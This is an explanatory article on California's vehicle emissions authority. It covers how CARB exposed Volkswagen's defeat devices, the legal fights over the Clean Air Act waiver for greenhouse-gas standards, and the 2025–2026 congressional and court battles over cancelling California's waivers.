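Some Volkswagen employees learned of the West Virginia results in March 2014. CARB, coordinating with EPA, began asking the company why its cars polluted so much more on the road than in laboratory tests, and asked more specific questions over the following months. Volkswagen set up a task force, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. At a meeting with CARB on 1 October 2014, employees blamed the excess emissions on driving patterns and technical problems.

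According to CARB's letter to Volkswagen of 18 September 2015, the company presented its own test results on 2 December 2014 and proposed to recalibrate the software. The agencies allowed a recall on condition that CARB could check whether the fix worked. The software update described in the plea agreement dates from about the same time, so owners who brought their cars in probably also got the steering-wheel check.

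In the spring of 2015, CARB's engineers tested a recalled 2012 model, which now failed the nitrogen-oxide limit on some of the official tests. Its emissions on the road were somewhat lower than before but still far too high. However, Volkswagen could always blame the road results on traffic, weather and hills, which change from one drive to the next.

The engineers therefore devised a new roller test. They repeatedly drove the middle section of the federal test, which lasts about 14 minutes and is normally driven once. The car sprayed more urea at the start, as Volkswagen had promised, but the dose was too small, and nitrogen oxides kept rising even though the catalyst was hot enough to work. CARB wrote in its letter that the purpose was to study the road results under controlled conditions. It did not write that it already suspected a switch. Most likely, the repeated section no longer matched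 any driving pattern the software was programmed to recognize, so the car behaved as it did on the road. The new test removed the pattern that identified the official test while holding the ordinary causes of high emissions constant.

CARB extended the work to newer cars and investigated why the on-board diagnostic system, which should warn the driver when emission controls fail, had not reported the problem. CARB was already familiar with these systems because it reviewed carmakers' applications covering them. EPA accepted compliance with California's diagnostic rules as proof of meeting its own.

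CARB gave Volkswagen its results on 8 July 2015. Both agencies made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels for sale without an explanation. On 27 July employees briefed supervisors in Germany. On 5 August two employees met a CARB official in Michigan and again said nothing about the software. Supervisors, hoping to get the 2016 cars approved, then signed off on a script that continued the concealment for a meeting at El Monte on 19 August.

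One employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted to CARB and EPA that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, while pretending that he had only just found out. The agencies made the case public on 18 September, when EPA issued its notice and CARB its letter. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that all three generations of the 2.0-litre engine had a second calibration that ran only during certification tests.

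### Cars, settlements and California's share

The first accusations covered about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. In November the agencies added 3.0-litre Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models, which brought the total to about 585,000, according to the plea agreement.

In January 2016, CARB rejected Volkswagen's recall plan for the 2.0-litre cars in California and issued its own notice of violation. EPA agreed with the rejection. In June 2016, the company settled the main civil claims over the 2.0-litre cars for up to $14.7 billion, as EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations* records. About $10 billion was for buying back cars and compensating owners, $2.7 billion for a fund to cut nitrogen oxides elsewhere, and $2 billion for electric-car charging and related projects. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to three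 felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

California had about 71,000 of the 2.0-litre cars, or roughly 15 percent. It received a similar share of the pollution fund, about $420 million after a later settlement over the larger engines added to the fund. Its share of the electric-car money was much larger, at $800 million of the $2 billion. Volkswagen was now paying for chargers for the kind of cars CARB had been trying to make carmakers supply since 1990.

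CARB approved a modification for the 2015 models that required a second nitrogen-oxide sensor and a new catalyst, but it removed only 80 to 90 percent of the excess emissions that the software had concealed. Owners could choose a buyback instead.

### What CARB's engineers and powers contributed

The threat to withhold approval got Volkswagen to admit its cheating after the threat of fines had failed. In April 2014 the task force showed a supervisor what the company might have to pay per car if regulators found the software, but Volkswagen kept lying for almost 16 more months. Carmakers need new approval for every model year, so the agencies could keep the 2016 diesels off the market because Volkswagen had not explained its cars' emissions, without having to prove fraud in court.

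The 3.0-litre engines show that CARB's threat to withhold approval was not enough without testing. On 27 January 2015 CARB told Volkswagen that it would not approve the 2016 models with these engines until Audi, which had developed them, confirmed that they did not share the 2.0-litre engines' problem. On 24 March Audi employees falsely assured CARB that they did not, and the next day CARB approved the cars. The company, the year and the threat were the same as in the 2.0-litre case, but this time CARB accepted Audi's word instead of testing the cars. Testing later in 2015 found evidence of defeat devices in these engines too. Volkswagen publicly denied this on 2 November, but Audi admitted it to EPA on 19 November.

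Testing on this scale was expensive. In her letter to Volkswagen about the larger engines, Hebert (2015), who ran CARB's emissions compliance division, wrote that the screening required "substantial resources" and offered to consider any information that reduced the cost when CARB settled the case. An agency without its own laboratory could have hired one, as the ICCT did, but it would have struggled to revise the test each time Volkswagen gave another explanation, and it would have needed its own engineers to know which explanations to doubt.

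CARB also had legal powers that the university lacked. The researchers could rent a car and publish their measurements, but Volkswagen had no obligation to respond to them. CARB could test cars that customers already owned, order recalls, and, as a condition of selling cars in California, require a carmaker to disclose how its emission controls worked.

California did not catch Volkswagen alone. EPA took part in the questioning and the decision to withhold approval, and its refusal would have blocked sales of the 2016 diesels nationwide. California could have blocked sales only in the state and, through section 177, in the other states that used its standards. Federal prosecutors brought the criminal case. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia engineers, said that the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated and CARB "carried the torch". He added that serendipity had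 played a major role.

CARB's record before 2014 was poor. It had approved the 2.0-litre cars for about five model years, and its laboratory's clean results in 2013 made them look compliant. Truck makers already had to meet emission limits in on-road tests, but no American rule required such tests for cars, even after the European findings. The road test that exposed the problem cost about $69,000, and CARB had the equipment and staff at the time to run one itself.

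Later in September 2015, CARB wrote to carmakers that it would begin using "enhanced testing procedures" for modern diesel cars, in addition to the tests it had used to certify them.

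## Greenhouse-gas standards and the disputes over the waiver, 2002–2024

In July 2002 California enacted Assembly Bill 1493 (AB 1493), the first state law on greenhouse gases from cars. It directed CARB to require the "maximum feasible and cost-effective reduction" in these emissions from private cars and light trucks, starting with 2009 models. Until then CARB had limited pollutants that harm people near the traffic, whereas carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted.

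Carbon dioxide also poses a different engineering problem, because no practical device removes it from a car's exhaust. Burning a gallon of gasoline produces about 8,900 grams of carbon dioxide, so a car that gets 30 miles per gallon emits nearly 300 grams per mile. A carmaker can lower that figure only by making the car burn less fuel or a different fuel. A limit on carbon dioxide therefore works much like a limit on fuel use, and opponents later based a legal argument on this similarity.

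In September 2004, CARB approved its limits on carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that leak from air conditioners. As in the low-emission vehicle programme, each large carmaker had to keep its fleet's average emissions below a limit that tightened between 2009 and 2016. CARB expected the rules to cut emissions by 30 percent by 2016. It applied for a waiver in December 2005.

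EPA delayed its decision on the request until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. In April 2007 the court held 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA could therefore regulate them, but it still had to decide whether California could. The Act bars a waiver if the state "does not need such State standards to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions". Los Angeles smog had always met that test, but carbon dioxide concentrations are about the same in California as elsewhere.

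### Two readings of "such State standards"

The answer depended on whether "such State standards" meant California's whole programme or only the standards in the request. EPA had set out the whole-programme reading in 1984, when opponents of a limit on soot argued that CARB had to show a need for that particular limit. EPA disagreed, on these grounds:

1. California first determines that its standards protect health "in the aggregate" as well as the federal ones do. "Such State standards" refers back to the same group.
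2. Since 1977 California has been free to set some limits looser than EPA's. No one could show that the state needs a looser carbon monoxide limit to fight carbon monoxide, so testing each limit alone would undo what Congress allowed.
3. "Conditions" means the causes of California's bad air, such as its mountains, its trapped layers of air and its huge number of cars. It does not mean the level of one pollutant.
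4. Those causes persist, so California needs its own programme, and EPA cannot refuse one standard within it for lack of need.

EPA applied the single-standard reading for the first time in *California State Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Standards* (2008), its refusal of the greenhouse-gas waiver. The argument ran as follows:

1. "Such State standards" could mean the whole programme, the rules for similar vehicles or the rules in the request. The plural proves little, because one request often contains several standards, and Congress left "in the aggregate" out of this criterion.
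2. In 1967 Congress justified the waiver by California's climate, topography and traffic. It accepted the burden on carmakers so that the state could treat local problems with local remedies.
3. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for decades or centuries and mix around the globe. California's mountains do not trap them, and its cars affect the concentration over the state no more than equal emissions elsewhere.
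4. No local condition causes the problem, so California does not need its own standards for it.

EPA could answer the point about looser limits by judging a loose carbon monoxide limit on the smog it helped to reduce, since that was the reason for loosening it. A bigger weakness was that EPA kept the whole-programme reading for local pollutants, so the same three words meant one thing for soot and another for carbon dioxide, although the statute draws no such distinction.

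Opponents of the waiver also had a good objection. Under the whole-programme reading, a rule with no connection to smog meets the criterion because California has other rules that reduce smog. When EPA reversed itself in *California State Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Standards* (2009), it replied that the criterion still had a purpose, because California's air might one day improve enough that the state no longer needed a programme. But such an improvement would justify refusing every California standard, so only the other two criteria and California's courts can check an individual one.

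The 1977 amendment makes the whole-programme reading stronger on the text, but the 1967 debates favour the single-standard reading. In both decisions EPA invoked the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in June 2024, so judges would now have to decide for themselves which reading is better.

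### The 2008 refusal and the 2009 grant

EPA's administrator, Stephen Johnson, announced the refusal on 19 December 2007, the day President Bush signed a law raising fuel economy standards. EPA said it was choosing "a national solution". The Congressional Research Service, in *California's Waiver Request to Control Greenhouse Gases Under the Clean Air Act* (2008), cited press reports that Johnson had acted against unanimous advice. His formal decision followed in March 2008.

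Johnson gave a fallback reason in case the effects of climate change counted as well as its causes. California had listed shrinking snowpack, wildfires, rising seas and damage to farming, and argued that no other state faced the same combination. Johnson replied that California's situation had to differ enough from the rest of the country's to justify separate standards. Officials from at least 13 other states had supported California by describing their own floods, storms and heat, and EPA suggested that this evidence might show California's situation was not extraordinary.

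California also argued that a warmer climate would worsen its smog. Johnson answered that the deciding factor was the cause of the warming, which was still not local.

President Obama ordered a review soon after taking office in January 2009. EPA received nearly 500,000 written comments and granted the waiver that summer, returning to the whole-programme reading. It also said the opponents would have lost even under the single-standard reading. Studies that CARB submitted suggested that climate change could add 1 to 10 parts per billion to summer ozone in polluted regions over the coming decades, so EPA saw a "logical link" between the greenhouse-gas limits and smog.

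That link is real, but it is a weak basis for this rule, since cars in a few American states account for a tiny part of global warming. The argument would also justify a waiver for almost anything that reduces greenhouse gases, and the whole-programme reading does not depend on it.

The Chamber of Commerce and the car dealers' association sued. A federal appeals court dismissed their case in April 2011 for lack of jurisdiction (EPA 2011), so it did not rule on either reading.

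### One car for three sets of rules

By 2009 carmakers faced the prospect of three overlapping sets of rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel economy standards, EPA was preparing greenhouse-gas limits, and CARB had its own. In May 2009 the Obama administration announced a national policy, covering 2012–2016 models, that a carmaker could meet with one fleet. Transport Topics, in *EPA Approves Calif.'s Waiver Request to Regulate Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, gave the target as about 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016, which equals about 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile.

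California agreed to treat cars that met the federal limits as meeting its own, starting with 2012 models, and the carmakers agreed to drop their lawsuits. CARB wrote California's commitment into its rules in February 2010. California's limits therefore had a separate effect only on 2009–2011 models. Legal Planet's *Climate change breaking news* (2009), a blog post from the day of the grant, predicted that the waiver's effect "may be largely symbolic".

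That was a fair description of the waiver's effect on tailpipe emissions after 2012, but it understated the waiver's effect on the bargaining. EHS Today's *EPA Grants Landmark California Emissions Waiver* (2009) reported that 14 states, together covering roughly 40 percent of the country's vehicles, were ready to follow California. Carmakers had the same reason to want a national deal as in the 1990s, when northeastern states threatened to copy California's low-emission vehicle rules.

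A second round covered 2017–2025 models. In July 2011 CARB again promised to accept compliance with the federal standards as compliance with its own, but it later made the promise conditional on the final federal rule keeping the reductions EPA had proposed. In January 2013 EPA granted a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars I, which included the greenhouse-gas limits and the zero-emission vehicle quota. EPA again applied the whole-programme reading.

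### The 2019 withdrawal and the fuel-economy argument

The arrangement lasted until the federal government wanted weaker limits. In January 2017, days before Obama left office, EPA confirmed the standards for 2022–2025 models. In April 2018, under President Trump, EPA declared the same standards too strict, and that August it proposed to freeze them at the 2020 level. CARB amended its rules so that meeting a weakened federal standard would no longer satisfy California's.

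In September 2019 EPA withdrew the 2013 waiver as it applied to greenhouse gases and electric cars in model years 2021–2025. It was the first time EPA had taken back a waiver, and section 209 contains no express provision for doing so. One of EPA's grounds was the single-standard reading. The other came from a different statute, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which governs fuel economy. It bars states from enforcing any law "related to" fuel economy standards. The Congressional Research Service sets out how NHTSA applied it:

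1. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so a limit on one controls the other.
2. A state limit on carbon dioxide is therefore "related to" fuel economy standards, and federal law preempts it.
3. An electric car quota changes the average fuel economy of a carmaker's fleet, so federal law preempts that too.
4. A preempted rule is void from the start, so EPA has nothing for which to grant a waiver.

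NHTSA did allow states to regulate refrigerant leaks, which have no bearing on fuel use.

Two federal trial courts, in Vermont and California, had rejected a similar argument in 2007. The 1975 act told NHTSA to consider other government standards when it set fuel economy targets, and the original text expressly included California's emission standards. Congress removed that mention when it reorganised the statute in 1994, but the Vermont judge found that Congress had not meant to change the law. He reasoned that a California standard with a waiver has the same standing as a federal one, so NHTSA must consider it.

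The physics and the breadth of the phrase "related to" both support NHTSA. But the history supports California, because Congress would have had little reason to tell NHTSA to account for standards that the same statute had made void. Neither trial court's ruling binds other courts. NHTSA's argument that an electric car quota is related to fuel economy is weaker than its argument about greenhouse-gas standards, since California originally adopted the quota to reduce smog.

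The withdrawal also barred the 14 states and the District of Columbia that had copied the greenhouse-gas limits from enforcing them. EPA added that section 177 covered only local and regional pollutants, so these states could not copy such limits even if California regained its waiver. California and its allies sued, but the administration changed before a court ruled.

### Contracts instead of a waiver

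On 25 July 2019, two months before EPA withdrew the waiver, CARB announced a framework agreement with Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen to protect part of the programme without EPA's involvement. The four companies together sold almost a third of the country's new cars.

The companies agreed to cut the average greenhouse-gas emissions of the cars they sold nationwide by 3.7 percent a year for model years 2022–2026. They could cover up to one percentage point of the yearly cut with credits for electric and other advanced cars. They also accepted California's authority and promised not to challenge it. In return, CARB would treat companies that kept to the deal as complying with the state's rules.

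The existing standards required cuts of nearly 5 percent a year, so the companies got an easier target as well as a settled one. Otherwise, they faced years of litigation while engineers designed the 2024 and 2025 models. If California won in court after the federal government had weakened its limits, carmakers would have had to sell different fleets in different states. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler judged the risk differently and sided with the Trump administration in court in October 2019, then withdrew from the case after it lost the 2020 election.

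The Justice Department's antitrust division opened an inquiry within weeks into whether the four companies had illegally agreed among themselves to restrict what they sold. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. That June, John Elias, a career official in the division, told Congress that the division's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. They denied a political motive. If Elias was right, the inquiry is weak evidence on whether such agreements break antitrust law. It did show other carmakers that signing could lead to a federal investigation.

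The deal was at first only a statement of terms, but in August 2020 the four companies and Volvo each signed a contract that California could enforce like any other. By then the federal government had settled on annual cuts of 1.5 percent, or about 7 percent over five years, compared with about 17 percent under the contracts.

Unlike a regulation, the contracts bound only the companies that signed them and expired after the 2026 models. Federal officials argued that the contracts were in effect emission standards, which section 209 bars CARB from enforcing without a waiver, but no court ruled on this objection to the car agreements. Stellantis, the successor to Fiat Chrysler, signed its own agreement in March 2024.

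CARB used the method again in 2023, when it formed the Clean Truck Partnership with truck makers. *Up in the Air* (Sussman, Lieban and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers with more than 90 percent of California's truck market promised to meet the state's standards whether or not the standards were in force. It notes that manufacturers could still pull out, and that companies outside the deal would gain if the state's rules fell. Such contracts therefore work best while regulation remains a credible threat.

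### Reinstatement and *Ohio v. EPA*

The Biden administration reversed the 2019 decision in two steps. In December 2021 NHTSA repealed its rule on preemption, concluding that Congress had never authorised it to issue one. In March 2022 EPA reinstated the waiver. It said it had only limited power to rescind a waiver and that fuel economy law was not among the three grounds for refusing one.

EPA also returned to the whole-programme reading, and again argued that California would pass the stricter test. It cited record fires, heat and water shortages, and locally raised carbon dioxide that makes coastal waters more acidic. EPA said California did not have to solve climate change by itself, because the state could reasonably decide that a small improvement was worth pursuing. EPA also withdrew its 2019 interpretation of section 177, reasoning that the section gives the agency no role.

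A group of states led by Ohio challenged the reinstatement, as did fuel producers. The states argued that section 209 violated the principle of equal sovereignty, which limits Congress's power to treat states differently. The Supreme Court had relied on that principle in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), when it struck down the formula for deciding which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules.

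In April 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected the states' equal sovereignty argument in *Ohio v. EPA*. No court had ever applied that principle to Congress's power over interstate commerce, which is much broader than its power over state elections. Even where the principle applied, *Shelby County* allowed Congress to treat states unequally if it showed that the difference was sufficiently related to the problem it was addressing.

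The court held that the challengers had no standing, or right to sue, on their claims that California did not need the standards and that fuel economy law preempted them, so it did not decide either question. Fuel producers said the rules reduced their sales, but the waiver covered models only through 2025, and the judges saw no evidence that carmakers would change their plans in the little time left. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling on the fuel producers' standing in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA*, but it decided only that they may sue.

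From 2008 to 2024, EPA refused or withdrew waivers for greenhouse-gas standards under Republican presidents and granted or restored them under Democratic ones. By the end of 2024, no federal appeals court had decided which reading of the waiver provision was correct.

### The case against the waiver

Critics of the waiver argue that California is making national policy without a mandate. A voter in Ohio cannot vote out California's governor, who appoints most of CARB's board. The objection had less force when CARB's rules dealt mainly with Los Angeles smog and required better catalysts. In 2022 CARB adopted Advanced Clean Cars II, which would require all new cars sold in the state to be zero-emission by 2035, and EPA granted a waiver for it in December 2024. Such a rule affects oil refineries in Texas, corn growers in Iowa who supply ethanol, and engine plants in Michigan.

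In 2023, trucking and fuel groups made a legal version of this argument against a similar rule for trucks. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance, and the groups argued that Congress had not clearly permitted EPA to let California require electric trucks. The doctrine fits awkwardly here because it restrains federal agencies that stretch their own powers, whereas a waiver lifts a federal ban and leaves California to act under state law. But the challengers can fairly reply that EPA's decision has national consequences whatever its legal form.

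California's defenders point out that other states choose to copy its rules, and that Congress or EPA decides whether to adopt them nationally. This is a good response to objections from Pennsylvania or New York, whose own governments chose the rules, but it does not fully address the effect on buyers in Ohio, which did not. A carmaker that has to sell electric cars in California at a loss may recover some of the money by charging more for gasoline cars elsewhere. How much it can pass on depends on competition, so the effect on any particular buyer is uncertain.

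Emissions cuts in the states that follow California can also be offset by increases elsewhere. Suppose a federal rule limits a carmaker's national average to 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and the states that follow California buy 40 percent of its cars. If the company cuts its average in those states to 220 grams, it can let its average in the other states rise to 270 and still meet the federal limit. California's rule would then shift emissions to other states without reducing the total. This happens only while the federal limit forces the company to cut emissions more than it otherwise would. If the federal limit is weak, as it was after 2020, a state rule does reduce the total.

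The objection that the waiver treats states unequally is stronger for greenhouse gases than it was for smog. Congress gave California special status in 1967 because it had the worst smog and had already set limits. Florida also faces rising seas and Colorado also has wildfires, but they may only choose between EPA's carbon dioxide limits and California's. Defenders usually reply that carmakers need to face no more than two standards, so one state has to write the second. That explains why Congress might allow only two standards, but not why California should write the second one for a global pollutant. California's claim to that role rests mostly on its laboratory and experience.

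The carmaker contracts raise the same concern. They covered cars sold in all 50 states, so the cars Ford sold in Ohio were subject to a target it had negotiated with a California agency. Ford was free to build cleaner cars than federal law required, and it could have refused to sign, but neither Congress nor any other state had approved the target.

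## The attempt to cancel the waivers through Congress, 2025–2026

On 14 February 2025, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin announced beside President Trump that he would send three of California's waivers to Congress as if they were new federal regulations. By 12 June, Congress and the President had cancelled all three without amending Section 209, and EPA had not found any of the three problems that would let it refuse a waiver.

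The attempt relied on the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996. The act requires a federal agency to report each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Congress then has about 60 days to pass a resolution disapproving the rule. Senators can normally block a bill unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate, but the CRA limits debate on these resolutions to ten hours, so a simple majority can pass one. If the President signs the resolution, the rule is void.

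Republicans held 53 Senate seats, enough to pass a resolution under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). They would have needed at least seven more votes to overcome a filibuster and repeal the waiver provision itself, as the Stop CARB Act proposed.

### The three rules

Advanced Clean Cars II required zero-emission vehicles to make up 35 percent of a carmaker's California sales in model year 2026 and 100 percent in 2035, though plug-in hybrids could fill up to a fifth of the quota. Advanced Clean Trucks set similar quotas for truck makers, rising by 2035 to between 40 and 75 percent of sales, depending on truck size. The third rule, the Omnibus, cut the nitrogen-oxide limit for heavy engines by 75 percent from model year 2024 and by 90 percent from 2027.

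The Omnibus rule limited a pollutant that forms smog, the problem Congress had in mind when it created the waiver in 1967. It did not require anyone to build an electric truck, although EPA presented the campaign as an end to California's "electric vehicle (EV) mandates".

### The Senate and its parliamentarian

EPA had maintained since 1996 that waivers were not rules and that the CRA did not apply to them. The GAO agreed in a 2023 decision and again in March 2025. The GAO had asked EPA why the agency was submitting documents that stated the CRA did not apply, and EPA's reply did not address the question. The Senate parliamentarian, the chamber's non-partisan adviser on procedure, heard arguments from both sides and agreed with the GAO.

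The House voted anyway, on 30 April and 1 May. It passed the resolution against Advanced Clean Cars II by 246 to 164, with 35 Democrats in favour. Several senators did not want to override the parliamentarian.

On 21 May the majority leader, John Thune, raised a point of order, a question of procedure that the Senate can settle by majority vote. Under it, a resolution would qualify for the fast procedure if it met all the requirements of section 802 of the CRA, or if the GAO had found the agency's action to be a rule. The GAO had found that the waivers were not rules, so the resolutions against them could qualify only on the first ground. Section 802 mostly concerns the wording of a resolution and the timetable that starts when Congress receives an agency's report. The point of order therefore seems to have treated the waivers as eligible because EPA had reported them, which left the parliamentarian's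 question unanswered.

The Senate adopted it and passed the three resolutions by slim majorities. Trump signed them on 12 June 2025.

### Whether a waiver is a rule or an order

Federal administrative law divides most agency decisions into rules, which set general policy for the future, and orders, which decide particular cases. The CRA covers only rules. Judge Beryl Howell, in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a ruling of September 2026 on a later set of waivers, sets out the GAO's reasoning, which runs as follows:

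1. The CRA borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions. A decision that is not a rule under the APA cannot be one under the CRA.
2. The APA treats the granting of a licence as an order, and its definition of a licence includes a "statutory exemption or other form of permission".
3. A waiver exempts California from the ban in section 209(a). EPA grants it by applying fixed criteria to the facts of one request, so it is an order.
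4. Even if a waiver were a rule, it would concern one named state. The CRA excludes rules "of particular applicability".

EPA's opposing argument rests on the waivers' effects. In a June 2026 press release about the later waivers, the agency wrote that they had "prospective, national effects" because they gave California and the states that copied it the force of federal law and displaced EPA's own authority. A waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II affects far more people than most federal rules, and Congress passed the CRA to increase its control over such important decisions. If effects didn't count, an agency could escape review by issuing an important decision as an order.

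EPA itself had answered this argument in 2009. It acknowledged that a waiver affects manufacturers and lets other states act, but pointed out that the waiver directly settles only whether California may enforce its own regulation. Manufacturers' duties come from California law, and other states' authority to act comes from section 177. EPA's 2009 reading of the text is the better one, because the definitions depend on what a decision legally does, not on how much it matters.

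In 2009 the oil industry's trade associations relied on EPA's view that a waiver was not a rule, but by 2021 the refiners' association was calling waivers "major" rules.

### Whether courts can review what Congress did

Winning the argument about definitions may not help California recover the three waivers. Section 805 of the CRA bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission under this chapter." The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has held that passing a disapproval resolution is such an action. In that case, over a cancelled rule on hunting in Alaska's wildlife refuges, the court agreed to consider constitutional objections but rejected them.

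Another obstacle for California is that courts are generally unwilling to enforce a chamber's own rules, and the state's complaint about the Senate is that it used the wrong voting procedure. Both houses passed the three resolutions and the President signed them, as with any bill that becomes law. Few people would doubt that Congress could have cancelled the same waivers in an ordinary act.

California and ten states that had copied at least one of the rules sued in the Northern District of California on the day Trump signed the resolutions. The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* lists their claims. They argue that EPA's relabelling of the waivers as rules was a pretext and that the CRA does not cover orders. They also argue that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does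 not give the federal government. The first argument is the most promising because it is aimed at EPA. The states can argue that each resolution cancels a "rule" EPA submitted and that no such rule existed. The government can reply that the resolutions identify each waiver by name, so it is clear what Congress meant to cancel.

The case has moved slowly, and by early November 2026 the court had not decided whether the resolutions were valid. The states amended their complaint in October 2025. That December the judge refused to let Texas and several trade groups join as defendants, reasoning that the federal government would adequately represent their interests. A trucking association and a construction group appealed that decision.

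### The bar on a similar waiver

A disapproval resolution cancels a rule. After that, the agency may not reissue the rule "in substantially the same form", or issue a new one that is substantially the same, unless Congress passes a law that specifically authorizes it.

The CRA doesn't define "substantially the same," and courts have had almost no occasion to interpret it, so it is unclear how much a new waiver would have to differ from the canceled ones. On a narrow reading, EPA could not approve the same quotas for the same years, but it could approve a rule that reached 100 percent in 2040 or allowed more hybrids. On a broad reading, it could not approve any electric-car quota for California.

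The bar also conflicts with section 209(b), which allows EPA to refuse a waiver for only three reasons. The resolutions added a fourth, that the waiver would resemble one Congress has cancelled, without amending the Clean Air Act. This reason would bind even an administration that wanted to approve the request. A carmaker or oil company could also sue to overturn any new waiver on this ground, and that uncertainty alone might discourage companies from investing to meet a new California rule.

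### What carmakers, states and CARB did

Carmakers had pressed for the cancellation. *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Toyota and General Motors were among those that lobbied for relief from California's rules. In 2021 General Motors had announced that it hoped to sell only zero-emission cars by 2035, the same target year as California's. But California's quota for 2026 was well above plug-in cars' share of sales there in 2023, and that share was lower still in most of the states that had copied the rule.

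Two of those states, Maryland and Vermont, had already announced in April and May 2025, before the Senate voted, that they would delay enforcing the car quotas. Their governors, a Democrat and a Republican, both cited practical problems such as too few chargers. The quotas were therefore in some trouble even without Congress. It is hard to say how much the resolutions by themselves changed what carmakers built, because that year Congress also ended the federal tax credit for electric-car buyers and the fines for missing fuel economy targets.

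California still had older standards with waivers that Congress had not touched. In September 2025 CARB adopted emergency regulations, which take effect without the usual months of notice, to make clear that carmakers and engine makers could certify their products to those older standards while the lawsuit continued. Without this fallback, CARB risked having no enforceable standard for some new vehicles, and companies would not have known how to get approval to sell them. If California won, the newer standards could apply again.

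In the Clean Truck Partnership of 2023, truck makers promised to meet California's standards even if those standards were not in force. The promise was meant to protect the programme against federal action like the resolutions. After they passed, the federal government told the companies to stop complying with the agreement, while California expected them to honour it.

In August 2025 Daimler Truck, Volvo, Paccar and International sued CARB in federal court in Sacramento, and the Justice Department joined the case on their side. It argued that the companies' agreement with CARB was an attempt to enforce emission standards without a waiver, which section 209(a) forbids. At the end of October the judge barred California from enforcing the agreement while the case continued. Federal officials had made a similar objection to the carmakers' contracts of 2019 and 2020 but did not get a ruling.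 The truck agreement was more vulnerable to this objection because it committed companies to the standards Congress had just disallowed, whereas the carmakers had accepted a separate national target.

### Six more waivers

On 12 June 2026, exactly a year after Trump signed the resolutions, EPA sent Congress four more waivers. One was the 2009 waiver for California's first greenhouse-gas limits, which was almost 17 years old. The second and third were the 2013 waiver for Advanced Clean Cars I and the 2022 decision that restored it. The fourth covered small engines, such as those in lawn mowers and leaf blowers. On 22 July EPA added two approvals for rules on ships and harbour boats.

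The choice of car waivers was probably deliberate. After losing Advanced Clean Cars II, California fell back on Advanced Clean Cars I, which contains limits on smog and soot, greenhouse-gas rules and electric-car quotas. A resolution against the older program would remove that fallback, and the bar on similar waivers would make it hard to replace.

California sued in Washington, D.C., on 22 June and asked for an injunction three days later. This time the state could act before Congress did. *Attorney General Bonta Files Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, argued that an order would only restore a position that had existed for years and would cost the federal government nothing.

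### Judge Howell's injunction

EPA's main defence was that it had only sent reports to Congress, and that section 805 barred courts from reviewing them. Howell compared this defence with EPA's own documents. In each of the four waiver decisions, EPA had stated that the CRA does not apply "because this action is not a rule". In a June 2026 press release, it announced that it had "determined that each of these waivers is a rule". The forms attached to its letters gave the proposed effective date of these supposedly final rules as "N/A", although the CRA requires agencies to report a rule before it takes effect.

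Howell concluded that EPA had either changed the waivers' legal status or misled Congress about it. She took EPA at its word and assumed it had changed their status. A change in the waivers' status under the APA is an agency decision, which courts can ordinarily review. Section 805 bars review only of actions taken under the CRA, such as sending the report. If it also barred review of every decision that led to a report, an agency could avoid judicial review of any action by calling it a rule and sending it to Congress.

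She agreed with EPA that courts cannot review how Congress responds to a report or forbid it to vote. She therefore did not accept the risk of a disapproval vote as a basis for the lawsuit, although she thought the risk was real. She gave more weight to a narrower injury. The holder of a federal licence is entitled to written notice and a chance to correct any problem before an agency begins to withdraw it. EPA had taken this protection away from California by relabelling the waivers as rules, which do not carry it.

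On 2 September 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the whole case. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the injunction barred EPA from relabelling California's waivers and required it to restore the position that existed before 12 June, including by withdrawing or correcting the press release. On 11 September she also ruled against EPA on the two vessel approvals.

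The government's best chance on appeal is probably *Mullin v. Doe*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier in 2026 about ending temporary protection for migrants from Syria and Haiti. The court read a ban on reviewing any "determination" to also cover the steps leading to a determination, and section 805 uses the same word. Howell distinguished the case because the immigration statute bars review of determinations "with respect to" a subject, a phrase that widens its scope and that the CRA lacks. She also noted that courts traditionally leave immigration to the executive but often decide whether something is a rule. These distinctions are reasonable, but a higher court could easily reject them.

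The administration appealed on 15 September. Its lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that the injunction intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). Oil and gas groups filed in support a few days later, and Thune and other Republican senators did the same on 4 November. California meanwhile asked Howell in October for a final judgment against the relabelling (Chiem 2026, *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*).

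### Votes after the injunction

Without waiting for the appeal, the House voted 216–211 on 15 September to cancel the approval of California's rule for ships in port, and 214–208 the next day to cancel the approval of its rule for harbour boats, according to Random Lengths News' *Congress Aims To Repeal Harbor Clean Air Rules* (2026).

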